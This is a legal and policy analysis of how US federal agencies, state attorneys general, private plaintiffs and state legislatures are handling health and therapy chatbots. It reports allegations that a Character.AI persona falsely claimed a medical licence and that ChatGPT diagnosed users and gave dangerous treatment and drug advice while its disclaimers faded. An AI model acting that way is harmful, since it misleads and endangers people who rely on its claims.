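The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In November, Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) still described a policy that the agency planned to develop. That could take a long time. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents came years later, according to Covington.

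No warning letter to a general chatbot's maker seems to have become public by early December. Becker's account therefore remains broadly right, but "stands down" wrongly suggests that the FDA has given up on the subject. The agency has taken expert advice, stated that its device policies still cover software for patients, and started work on generative AI, but it has not told the companies with the most users whether any of this applies to them.

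### Light touch, lack of staff or lack of authority

Good evidence suggests that the FDA is regulating lightly on purpose. The agency described its January guidances as cutting regulation. When the FDA (2026) announced the discussion paper, it linked the project to the Trump administration's aim of using AI to bring medical products to market faster. The administration also wants less state regulation of AI, as its December 2025 order shows, and strict federal rules for chatbots would fit badly with that goal.

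Cooley's explanation, that the FDA lacks time and resources, also has some support. In March 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services announced that the agency would lose about 3,500 full-time staff, though it promised to spare device reviewers. At the November meeting, Zuckerman doubted whether an understaffed agency could monitor products that constantly change. But a staff shortage explains slow guidance better than it explains why the FDA has taken none of the less demanding steps on chatbots. A warning letter takes far fewer resources than a lawsuit, and the FDA was able to send one to WHOOP.

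The agency may also doubt its authority over general-purpose tools. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question its power over devices that can do a doctor's job. Recent court decisions give the FDA reason to be careful. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. In March 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule that treated tests designed and used within a single laboratory as medical devices. The court regarded the tests as professional services rather than physical products.

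A chatbot company could use that argument and say that advice is also a service. The FDA could reasonably reply that Congress excluded only certain software from the definition of a device in 2016, which would have made little sense if software were never a device. Daniel Aaron, a law professor at the University of Utah, told Payne that the exclusions don't apply to autonomous AI. That answers the objection for a depression app. For a general assistant, the harder question is still whether its maker intended a medical use.

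All three explanations are probably partly true, but they fit different products. Doubt about its authority is a reasonable basis for the FDA to hesitate over ChatGPT or Emilie, but a poor one for ignoring an app that promises to treat depression. Policy and priorities seem to better explain the FDA's inaction on such apps.

### Robertson's complaint and the case for restraint

Christopher Robertson, the Boston University law professor, thinks the FDA is letting companies evade their duties. He told Payne that it was giving them "carte blanche like the Wild Wild West", even though Congress had been clear about the agency's authority. Sara Gerke of the University of Illinois said many chatbots marketed as wellness products might fall outside the FDA's oversight, but others might avoid meaningful compliance if the agency "turns a blind eye".

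In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that poorly designed rules could discourage investment, give foreign competitors the lead, and hurt patients by delaying access to useful tools. It supported ranking risk by autonomy and consequences, but asked the FDA not to apply the word "device" to tools outside the statutory definition. Its members include device makers and AI developers, so its preference for a narrow definition is unsurprising.

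The best argument for restraint is that a general assistant would be hard to review. The FDA normally reviews a product for a stated use, and a general assistant has no fixed list of uses. Its maker would have to test it on chest pain, pregnancy, drug interactions and everything else people ask about, then repeat much of that testing when the model changed. To avoid this, a company might make its assistant refuse all medical questions. Someone with chest pain would then get no warning, while others would be spared bad advice. Nobody has a good estimate of which effect would be larger.

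This argument is persuasive for general assistants but not for dedicated treatment apps, which do have a stated use, so Robertson's complaint is stronger against the apps. It is reasonable to ask a company that charges people for depression treatment to show that the treatment works.

The FDA could also hold back from enforcement and still state its policy publicly. It has already told wellness companies which claims it will leave alone and which it won't. For general assistants, it could announce that it will not enforce device rules when they answer ordinary health questions, and name what would lead it to enforce them, such as a claim to diagnose or a feature that adjusts medication. Companies would then know when to expect enforcement, and critics could challenge a specific policy.

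### Courts will rarely force the FDA to act

Someone who agrees with Robertson cannot easily get a court to order the FDA to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners awaiting execution had asked the agency to stop states from using drugs for lethal injection that it had not approved for that purpose. The FDA refused and the prisoners sued. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. The Court thought an agency was better placed than judges to decide whether it has the resources for a case, whether it is likely to win and whether the case fits its priorities.

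Congress can override the presumption with a statute that tells an agency when it must act. The Court also left open whether the presumption applies when an agency refuses to act only because it believes it has no jurisdiction, or when it adopts a policy so extreme that it abandons its duties. The FDA's reason for not acting could therefore matter in court. Judges would almost never review a decision based on priorities or staffing, but if the agency said outright that chatbots were beyond its power, a judge might be more willing to check whether that was correct.

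Daniel Zinsmaster of the law firm Dinsmore told Payne that the FDA had declined to comment on Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals because the matter was outside its purview. A refusal to comment falls short of a formal denial of jurisdiction, so it would be a weak basis for such a challenge.

Patients and state boards cannot enforce federal device law. Under 21 U.S.C. 337, enforcement belongs to the federal government, except for some food cases that states may bring. Pennsylvania's board therefore could not have sued Character.AI under federal law for selling an unapproved device, however strong the evidence, and had to use state law instead.

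### Silence leaves the states more room

The FDA's inaction also weakens the 1976 pre-emption clause (now 21 U.S.C. 360k) as a defence against state laws, because the clause applies only where federal requirements exist. The Supreme Court has explained how specific those requirements must be.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr sued under Florida law after her pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared the device as substantially equivalent to one already on the market, without a full review of its safety. Medtronic also argued that federal rules on manufacturing and labelling displaced Lohr's claims, but the Court found these rules too general to do so because they applied to nearly every kind of medical device.

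In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), by contrast, the Court ruled for the manufacturer. A balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery during surgery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding form of review, and the company could not make changes to the design or labelling that affected safety without the agency's permission. The Court held that the approval imposed requirements specific to the catheter, so Riegel could not use New York law to demand a different design. A patient can still sue if the manufacturer violated the FDA's requirements.

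The maker of a consumer chatbot that the FDA has never reviewed has a weaker defense against state lawsuits than the maker of Lohr's pacemaker did, because it has no approval or even a clearance to cite. Enforcement discretion would not help either, because a decision to leave a product alone doesn't require its maker to do anything. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a boat-engine company's argument that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards should block a state lawsuit over the lack of one.

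Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act would still have protection from federal pre-emption if the FDA regulated chatbots. Under the agency's regulation (21 CFR 808.1), the pre-emption clause in federal device law does not displace state licensing of medical practice or general laws, such as those on unfair trade practices, that are not limited to devices. A state law that set safety standards specifically for therapy chatbots would be much more vulnerable to pre-emption.

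That exposure depends on what the FDA eventually does. If it gave a depression chatbot premarket approval, *Riegel* would protect the maker against many state requirements that go beyond the FDA's. Clearance would usually offer less protection, although courts have sometimes found that FDA rules for a particular type of moderate-risk device are specific enough to override state law. At the November meeting, Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen worried that companies would use FDA authorisation to shield themselves when people were harmed.

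## Consumer-protection suits over health AI, from Texas to OpenAI

State attorneys general acted against health AI before any medical board did and have brought more cases. They mostly use general consumer-protection laws, which the federal pre-emption clause for medical devices does not override. These laws prohibit misleading customers, so an attorney general can sue a company even if its chatbot never claimed to have a medical licence. Many of the cases are only partly about health.

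### What an attorney general has to prove

In Florida, a practice is deceptive if it would probably mislead a customer who was "acting reasonably in the circumstances" and leave that customer worse off. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI quotes this test from a 2003 decision of the state's supreme court. Many other states use a very similar test, as does the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices nationally.

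Under a test like Florida's, an attorney general suing the Baltimore app in the earlier example would start with its advertisement, "a doctor's answer without the wait". The attorney general would have to show that reasonable people would probably think a doctor answers their questions, that no doctor does, and that the difference matters to them. Whether the app practised medicine would be irrelevant. A medical board doesn't have to show that a customer was misled, but it does have to link the company to a false claim of a licence or to an act of medicine.

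A company can break consumer-protection law without breaking medical licensing law, or the reverse. If it employed licensed doctors but exaggerated its chatbot's accuracy, it could deceive customers without any licensing problem. A chatbot that truthfully described itself as unlicensed software and then diagnosed depression might deceive nobody, but a licensing board could still call the diagnosis unlicensed practice.

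Disclaimers matter more in a deception case, because "the circumstances" include whatever else the company told the user. Character.AI's notices that its characters are fictional should therefore help it more against an attorney general than against Pennsylvania's board.

Attorneys general often add a claim of unfairness, which doesn't require a false statement. Under the test that Florida cites, the practice must cause consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably have avoided, and its benefits must not outweigh that injury. A court applying this test to medical advice would have to weigh the harm a chatbot did to some people against the benefit to those it sent to hospital in time.

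### The accuracy figures that Pieces Technologies advertised

Texas settled the earliest of these cases on 18 September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals generative AI to summarise patients' records and draft clinical notes for doctors and nurses. Patients never used the software themselves. At least four Texas hospitals had it, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*.

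Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces advertised a rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and a rate of "severe" ones below 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. The two figures are equal.

The attorney general's office said its investigation found that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that the office alleged a possible violation of the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. The company settled, so no court ruled on the dispute.

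A rate that low is very hard to establish. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur in fewer than one output in 100,000, a tester would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors. The result would also depend on what the tester counted as severe. A hospital that saw only the rate could not have judged whether enough outputs were checked or whether the definition of "severe" was reasonable.

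To address that problem, Pieces agreed in the settlement to make clear and conspicuous disclosures about its metrics, including what an advertised measure means and how the company calculated it, according to Mondaq's *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*. Pieces paid nothing, and it told Healthcare Dive that it had signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, which is a business's formal promise to a state without admitting fault.

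Manatt took the case as a reminder that states do not need new legislation to regulate AI. That is true of false advertising, as Texas showed almost 20 months before Pennsylvania's board sued. But the settlement only governs what Pieces tells its customers, so the company could comply by publishing a higher error rate and selling the same software.

### Texas and the therapy chatbots

On 18 August 2025, Texas opened an investigation of the consumer chatbot platform Character.AI and of Meta AI Studio, a tool for building and sharing chatbots. The Texas Attorney General said in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (2025) that the platforms may be "misleadingly marketing themselves as mental health tools". Ticong (2025) reported in *Meta, Character.AI Accused of Misleading Kids With AI Tools 'Disguised as Therapy'* that the state had issued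 civil investigative demands for information.

The allegations were similar to those Pennsylvania's board later made about Emilie. The attorney general's office said that chatbots impersonated licensed mental-health professionals, made up qualifications and claimed to offer private, trustworthy counselling, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI chatbot scrutiny intensifies* (2025). Consumer law is most useful against the last of these, because a licensing board has little authority over a false promise of privacy from a chatbot that never claims to be a doctor. Character.AI's later plan to auction its users' chats shows how much such a promise can matter.

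Little seems to have followed in public, and Texas had not sued Character.AI by mid-October 2026. Texas may have found something, since an investigation can continue quietly for years. The demands are good evidence that a large state took fake therapists seriously, but not that it could win a case about them.

### Kentucky's suit and the FTC's inquiry

Kentucky sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot. Attorney General Russell Coleman sued under the state's consumer-protection and data-protection acts, among other laws, and asked the court to bar the company from further deceptive or unfair practices, according to Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026). He also wants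 penalties of at least $2,000 per violation, LegalReader reports.

The suit is mainly about children. Coleman says Character.AI exploits their inability to tell real friends from artificial ones. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI* summarises allegations about weak age checks, poor chat filters, sexually explicit material and substance abuse. Chatbots that called themselves licensed mental-health professionals are a smaller part of the case. Kentucky could win everything it asks for without a court deciding whether the chatbots' claims to be licensed were deceptive.

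Character.AI replied that it was reviewing the allegations and had already stopped American users under 18 from having open-ended chats. That restriction addresses some of Kentucky's complaint about children, but it would not protect an adult who believed a chatbot posing as a psychiatrist. Since the company has filed for bankruptcy, Kentucky would probably have to wait with other creditors to collect any penalties it won.

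In May, Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) suggested that Kentucky's case and the government inquiries under way might signal a new wave of enforcement. In one of the federal inquiries, the FTC ordered Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and four other companies in September 2025 to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots, especially for effects on children and teenagers. The FTC issued the orders under its power to gather information for a study, which does not require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law.

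The FTC's inquiry seems to have produced no public findings or enforcement action by early December 2026. The agency could use its ordinary powers against deception to act on a chatbot's false claim to be a therapist, without deciding whether the chatbot is a medical device. The Consumer Federation of America's coalition had asked it to do so three months before the inquiry began. Becker wrote only about the FDA, but the FTC has also left chatbots that pose as clinicians mostly to the states.

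### Florida against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, becoming the first state to sue over ChatGPT. It accuses them of unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices and asks the court to end what it calls a public nuisance. ChatGPT has a free version, but Florida argues that consumer law still applies because free users give their data in exchange for the service.

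Only a handful of the complaint's 171 paragraphs of factual allegations are about medical advice. Most of the rest concern children, suicide, violence, delusions and Altman's character. The health allegations make a fairly simple argument:

- OpenAI's social media posts promoted ChatGPT for managing users' healthcare and did not disclose that it can be wrong.
- People came to believe that ChatGPT could diagnose them, and OpenAI knew that they were relying on it.
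- That reliance was dangerous, as a study and a death in Texas showed.

The study, a randomised trial published this year, found that people who used AI systems to diagnose themselves did no better than people who relied on their own methods. In one case, two users described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

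Florida describes the result as misdiagnosis by the AI, which is a little misleading. The models did much better when the researchers gave them the full case descriptions directly, so a good part of the problem lay in the conversations, where users left out details or missed the correct suggestion. The study also tested older models. It still supports Florida's main point, because OpenAI sells ChatGPT to ordinary people, and a product that works only when a researcher operates it would disappoint them.

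The person who died was Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old whose parents had sued OpenAI three weeks earlier. Florida took its account of his death from coverage of their lawsuit, so it is not independent evidence.

Florida alleges that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, properly tested, capable of complex tasks and having human characteristics. Its list of deceptive claims does not include any claim to be a doctor. Some of the listed claims are vague, and companies often defend vague praise as *puffery*, sales talk that no reasonable person would rely on. "Safe" is also harder to disprove than a stated error rate, which Texas had in the Pieces case. Florida would first have to establish what OpenAI had promised. The health advertisements may be easier to challenge because they tie the general praise to a particular use.

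The maximum penalty is $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a company acts wilfully if it should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total depends heavily on how the court counts violations, since a thousand could bring penalties of up to $10 million and a million up to $10 billion. On 28 September Florida also asked for a temporary injunction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026). No decision had been reported by early December.

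### Eight more states in October

Other states were already investigating OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026) reported that on 12 June New York's attorney general sent the company a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of states, with questions about advertising, minors, older users and the handling of health data. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

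On 14 October the attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents, and their second is that it collected children's data without proper consent.

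The states allege harms that include dangerous medical advice, violence, suicide, paranoia, bad tax advice and damage to critical thinking. They also raise AI agents that break into computer systems, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of them. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, began a public statement with children, but she also put the medical allegation near the front: "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice".

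*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article in the newsletter Platformer, reports that all the attorneys general suing OpenAI except Arizona's are Republicans. The Republicans joined the suit even though the Trump administration has tried to limit state regulation of AI. Far more attorneys general, 42, took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta over social media.

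These suits are weaker evidence of a health trend than they appear. Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages, so the suits are closer to one legal theory filed eight times than to eight separate judgements. That theory comes from the social media cases and would probably exist even if nobody had ever asked ChatGPT a medical question. Becker was right that states were doing most of the enforcing, but most of their cases are about child safety.

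The health allegations could still have an effect. If one of these courts held that calling a general assistant "safe" was deceptive because it gave bad medical advice, every maker of such an assistant would have to reconsider what it says about health, even if no board had acted and neither had the FDA.

OpenAI replied that it has age-specific protections that many competitors lack, and that it would work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, with tighter safeguards and parental controls. The reply, like most of the allegations, is about young people, and it does not address whether an adult can trust ChatGPT with a medical question.

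### Patients who sued over ChatGPT's advice

Private lawsuits deal with medical advice far more directly. Sam Nelson's parents, Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott, sued OpenAI on 12 May 2026. They say their son used ChatGPT for guidance on combining drugs, and it encouraged him to take Xanax, a prescription sedative, for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) reports the suit's claim that Xanax, kratom and alcohol together killed him in May 2025. The parents argue that ChatGPT practiced medicine without a license when it recommended doses, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*.

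Scott Winters, a 55-year-old Florida pastor who sued OpenAI in July, gives the most detailed account of medical advice from ChatGPT. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* describes his suit as reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice, but Nelson's parents had made a similar claim two months earlier.

Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's warnings became rarer as its conversations with the pastor grew longer. In October 2024 he asked why his thigh went numb, and ChatGPT listed possible causes and told him to consult a healthcare provider. By February 2025 it was interpreting his prostate test and offering a treatment plan with medications. He uploaded X-rays and laboratory results, and ChatGPT diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such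 as blood pressure.

When he had dizzy spells, ChatGPT advised him to rest in a recliner and said his condition would not count as serious until he had at least eight to ten more episodes. On 13 July 2025 he mentioned tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT told him this was "not something dangerous". Hours later he had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs. His doctors said his immobility had probably caused it.

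These are allegations, and the complaint quotes selected messages from a very long record. If they are accurate, ChatGPT assessed a sick man, diagnosed him and told him what to do about it, apparently without ever saying it was a doctor. That is much more serious than Emilie inventing a licence and offering the Pennsylvania investigator an assessment.

At least two other suits raise similar issues. CBS News reported on one in which a man alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment for his mental-health struggles, and that a crisis followed. The other concerns the woman with epilepsy whose medication schedule ChatGPT allegedly designed.

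### Borrowing a licensing law

A private plaintiff usually cannot enforce a medical licensing law directly, because boards and prosecutors do that, but may be able to use the law as part of another claim. The pastor's lawyers try this in two ways, both under California law because OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco.

The first is *negligence per se*, under which breaking a safety law can count as carelessness. California's Evidence Code presumes that a defendant was careless if four conditions hold:

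- The defendant violated a statute or similar rule.
- The violation caused the injury.
- The injury resulted from the kind of event that the rule was meant to prevent.
- The injured person belongs to the group that the rule was meant to protect.

The lawyers say OpenAI violated section 2052 of California's Business and Professions Code, which bans practising medicine without a licence. If a judge agreed on all four conditions, OpenAI would have to show that it had taken reasonable care, instead of the pastor having to show that it hadn't. That would be a real advantage for the pastor, because only OpenAI knows well how its software works.

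Causation is the weak point, because the lack of a licence does not by itself injure anyone. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman said an unlicensed chiropractor had paralysed her, and the trial judge let the jury treat his lack of a licence as evidence of negligence. New York's highest court ordered a new trial, reasoning that she had to show he had treated her without proper skill or care, whether or not he was licensed. New York's legislature later changed the rule, and the decision never bound California courts, but OpenAI can make the same argument.

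The pastor's obvious reply is that a competent doctor would have sent him to hospital, which seems right on the facts he alleges. But that argument is also enough on its own to support ordinary negligence, which he claims separately, so the licensing law may add little beyond shifting the burden of proof.

His lawyers also rely on a newer California law that applies the state's rules on medical titles to AI systems, but it took effect on 1 January 2026, more than five months after his embolism. Nelson's parents have the same timing problem, since their son died in 2025. The law also concerns words that imply a licence, whereas the pastor's lawyers mostly point to ChatGPT's confident tone and its use of his medical history. A court could easily decide that these do not amount to claiming to be a doctor.

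The second route is California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, a plaintiff can use it to sue over a violation of almost any other law, including section 2052. The remedies are narrower, mainly an injunction and the return of money or property, so it would not compensate the pastor for his injuries. But he could use it to seek an order much like the one Pennsylvania's board wants, without waiting for California's medical board to act.

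The order he wants goes much further than Pennsylvania's. OpenAI would have to program ChatGPT to refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment, and to end the conversation when someone needs immediate medical help. It would also have to suspend its consumer health products until independent auditors found them safe.

The audit is a reasonable request for a product that OpenAI designed for health. Ending conversations during an emergency could be dangerous, unless the system first told the person to call an ambulance. A ban on all questions about diagnosis would protect some people from advice like that given to the pastor, but deny many others useful answers. He also wants OpenAI to destroy GPT-4o, the model he used.

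### OpenAI's defence and the wait for a ruling

OpenAI replied to the pastor that ChatGPT is not a doctor. It responded similarly about Nelson, saying that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that he had used a version that is no longer available. Both replies may be true, but neither addresses the main allegation, that ChatGPT behaved like a doctor towards people who then relied on it. Retiring the older model matters more for an injunction than for damages, because a court has less reason to restrain a product that nobody can use.

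The disclaimer argument may depend on when ChatGPT gave its warnings. OpenAI could show the court that in October 2024 ChatGPT told the pastor to see a professional. His lawyers would answer that it had mostly stopped doing so by the following summer, when its advice was most dangerous. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* also notes the dropped disclaimer. A warning that appears less often as a user's trust grows protects the company less than one that appears with each risky answer.

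OpenAI can also raise Section 230 and free speech as defences. No court seems to have ruled on any of these defences in a case about ChatGPT's medical advice, or decided whether such advice can be unlicensed practice. A first ruling could come from San Francisco, where many of the private suits against OpenAI now form a single coordinated proceeding. Meanwhile, judges in nine states will consider largely the same consumer-protection claims and may rule differently.

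## State laws written for health chatbots

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. Duane Morris told its clients that the lack of an AI statute leaves no regulatory gap, but many legislatures either disagreed or did not want to wait for a court to confirm it. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by 1 September and that at least eight had laws specifically on mental-health chatbots. Rhode Island is in both groups, so the total is at least 19 states.

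That total overstates how much of this legislation is about medicine. The companion laws mostly concern disclosure, children and suicide. Several also bar chatbots from claiming to be mental-health professionals, and Colorado's extends the ban to other health care providers, dietitians and attorneys. Nine of the twelve companion laws do not take effect until 2027.

At least for false credentials, California's new statute lets a regulator do something that would otherwise take a long argument in court. That is a more useful test of the new statutes than their number, which can't prove that the old laws were inadequate.

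### California's rule on medical titles

California already made it a crime for unlicensed people to use titles that imply a health licence. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that October, applies those rules to any person or entity that "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses a forbidden title in its "advertising or functionality". The law also forbids wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice.

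The licensing board for each profession enforces AB 489 and can ask a court for an injunction. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. The law sets no fine of its own, so the penalty depends on which older rule the company broke.

California officials described the change in different ways. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) says the bill "clarifies" that the title rules apply to AI developers and deployers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) says existing law explicitly covered only individuals or corporations posing as medical providers. The legislature's lawyers wrote that the bill expanded existing crimes. A company sued over something its chatbot said before 2026 would prefer the last description, because it suggests that the old rules did not cover chatbots.

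The California Medical Association and SEIU California, a union, sponsored the bill, so doctors had much the same professional interest here as in Pennsylvania. The Medical Board of California also supported it, and the board's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) lists its next steps as a newsletter article and work on an enforcement code for the new law. Neither the medical board nor the psychology board had publicly used AB 489 against a chatbot maker by early December.

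### What AB 489 would settle about "Emilie"

Pennsylvania's board has to persuade a court that the chatbot's words count as the company's conduct. If the Pennsylvania investigator, William King, had held his conversation in Sacramento and the character Emilie had claimed a California licence, California's board could have skipped most of that argument. AB 489 makes developers and deployers responsible for forbidden titles in their systems, and Character Technologies both develops and deploys the chatbot.

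California's board could also get an injunction over the false title alone, while it is arguable whether the Pennsylvania Act allows this. Because California counts each use separately, Emilie's title, its claim to be licensed and its licence number might count as three violations in one chat.

The company could still argue about the word "functionality", which AB 489 does not define, but it would be hard to define a chatbot's functionality without including its replies. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), on AI and psychotherapy, is clearer. Its amended text covers terms in an AI system's "advertising, interface, or outputs".

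AB 489 would not settle the company's other defences, which are that its characters are fictional and that Section 230 and the First Amendment protect it. The last two rest on federal law, so the company could raise them against a new state law too.

California's AB 489 also doesn't cover a chatbot that diagnoses depression without using a title or implying that a licensed human is involved. The law makes cases like Emilie's easier, but Roee Amir and colleagues thought Emilie was an easy case and that dedicated therapy products would be the hard ones.

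### Illinois and Nevada restrict the therapy itself

Illinois regulates the therapy a chatbot provides as well as what the chatbot claims to be. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025, bars individuals and companies from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. A company can therefore break the law even if its chatbot truthfully calls itself software. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the Act and, after a hearing, can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances.

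The Act restricts therapists too. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or "detect emotions or mental states".

The Act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health. On its own, "improve" could cover a meditation app, so the legislature exempted self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. Like the FDA's wellness policy, this exemption gives companies an incentive to describe a product as help with stress and avoid the word "therapy". It is less clear how the Act applies to a general assistant when a user starts to confide in it. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT as a therapist, but some of those conversations would look much like therapy to an outsider.

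The Illinois law's definition of "licensed professional" leaves out physicians, so on a literal reading a psychiatrist could not offer therapy in the state. The legislature presumably meant to exempt doctors from the limits on AI, and a court would probably read the law that way.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) prohibits a company from claiming that its AI system can provide professional mental health care or is a therapist, psychiatrist or doctor. The company also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation, and the state's Division of Public and Behavioral Health can investigate and sue.

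Both of Emilie's titles are on Nevada's list. But when the system makes the claim, the company breaks the law only if it "knowingly" caused or programmed the system to do so. Character Technologies could plausibly say that it did not know about one character among more than eighteen million, at least until somebody complained. California's law has no such requirement, which makes it stronger against a platform where users create the characters.

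The words "specifically programmed" clearly cover an app built to treat depression, but probably not a general assistant that people use for the same purpose. The Reason Foundation argues in *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that the law could deny residents a new form of safe and effective treatment. It is too early to call these products safe and effective as a group, since the evidence from trials such as Therabot's comes from closely monitored use. Still, the law has the strange result that a company may not offer Nevada residents a chatbot it designed with clinicians and tested on patients, while residents can still discuss their depression with a chatbot not designed for that purpose.

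### Utah allows the chatbots and regulates them

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, covers generative AI chatbots that hold conversations like those between a person and a therapist. It applies if the supplier presents the chatbot as able to help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. Tools that only play scripted exercises are exempt.

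The supplier must make the chatbot disclose that it is AI and not a human:

- before the user can start
- at the beginning of a conversation, if the user has been away for more than seven days
- whenever the user asks whether AI is involved

Utah also bars suppliers from selling what users type or using it to target advertisements, and limits the sharing of health information. The Division of Consumer Protection can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation. A court can order the supplier to give up money it made by breaking the law, and can impose a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation of an earlier order. Suppliers that file a safety policy with the state get a defence against some claims (Moen, 2026, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*).

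The Utah law would do little about Emilie's false licence. King asked whether Emilie was licensed, not whether it was AI, so his question would not have triggered the duty to answer truthfully. The notice that Emilie was not a real person might have partly met the requirement for the first disclosure. Utah would have to use its ordinary licensing or consumer-protection laws to act on the false licence number.

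The privacy rules look more useful after Character.AI's bankruptcy, in which users' chats became an asset that could be sold. But the rules would protect only users of chatbots that meet the definition, and it isn't clear that a role-play platform does.

Utah also makes individual agreements with companies. Cooley describes one with ElizaChat, a mental-health chat app, which follows agreed terms in return for regulatory flexibility. Companies have good reason to prefer this to Nevada's approach. Whether users are better off depends on the terms and how closely the state monitors compliance.

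### How many of the seven "bans" are bans

Ruder counted seven states in November that ban AI therapy chatbots: Illinois, Nevada and the five below, which all passed their laws in 2026.

| State | In force in 2026 | What a company may not do | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | July | Offer AI therapy unless a licensed professional provides it | Unfair-trade-practices law |
| Vermont | 17 June | Offer AI mental health services unless a professional provides them | Attorney general and private lawsuits |
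| Rhode Island | 22 June (disputed) | Offer AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | State health office can investigate |
| Tennessee | 1 July | Claim that its AI can act as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 per violation, and private lawsuits |
| Colorado | 12 August | Claim that its AI provides psychotherapy or equals a professional's services | Consumer-protection law |

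Maine's and Vermont's laws can fairly be called bans, though Orrick, a law firm, notes that Maine makes an exception for approved research. The Vermont General Assembly's *No. 156* (2026) defines a mental health professional broadly enough to include unlicensed psychotherapists, so it protects the role of humans more than that of licence holders. Vermont's law could lead to lawsuits sooner than Illinois's because private parties can sue under it.

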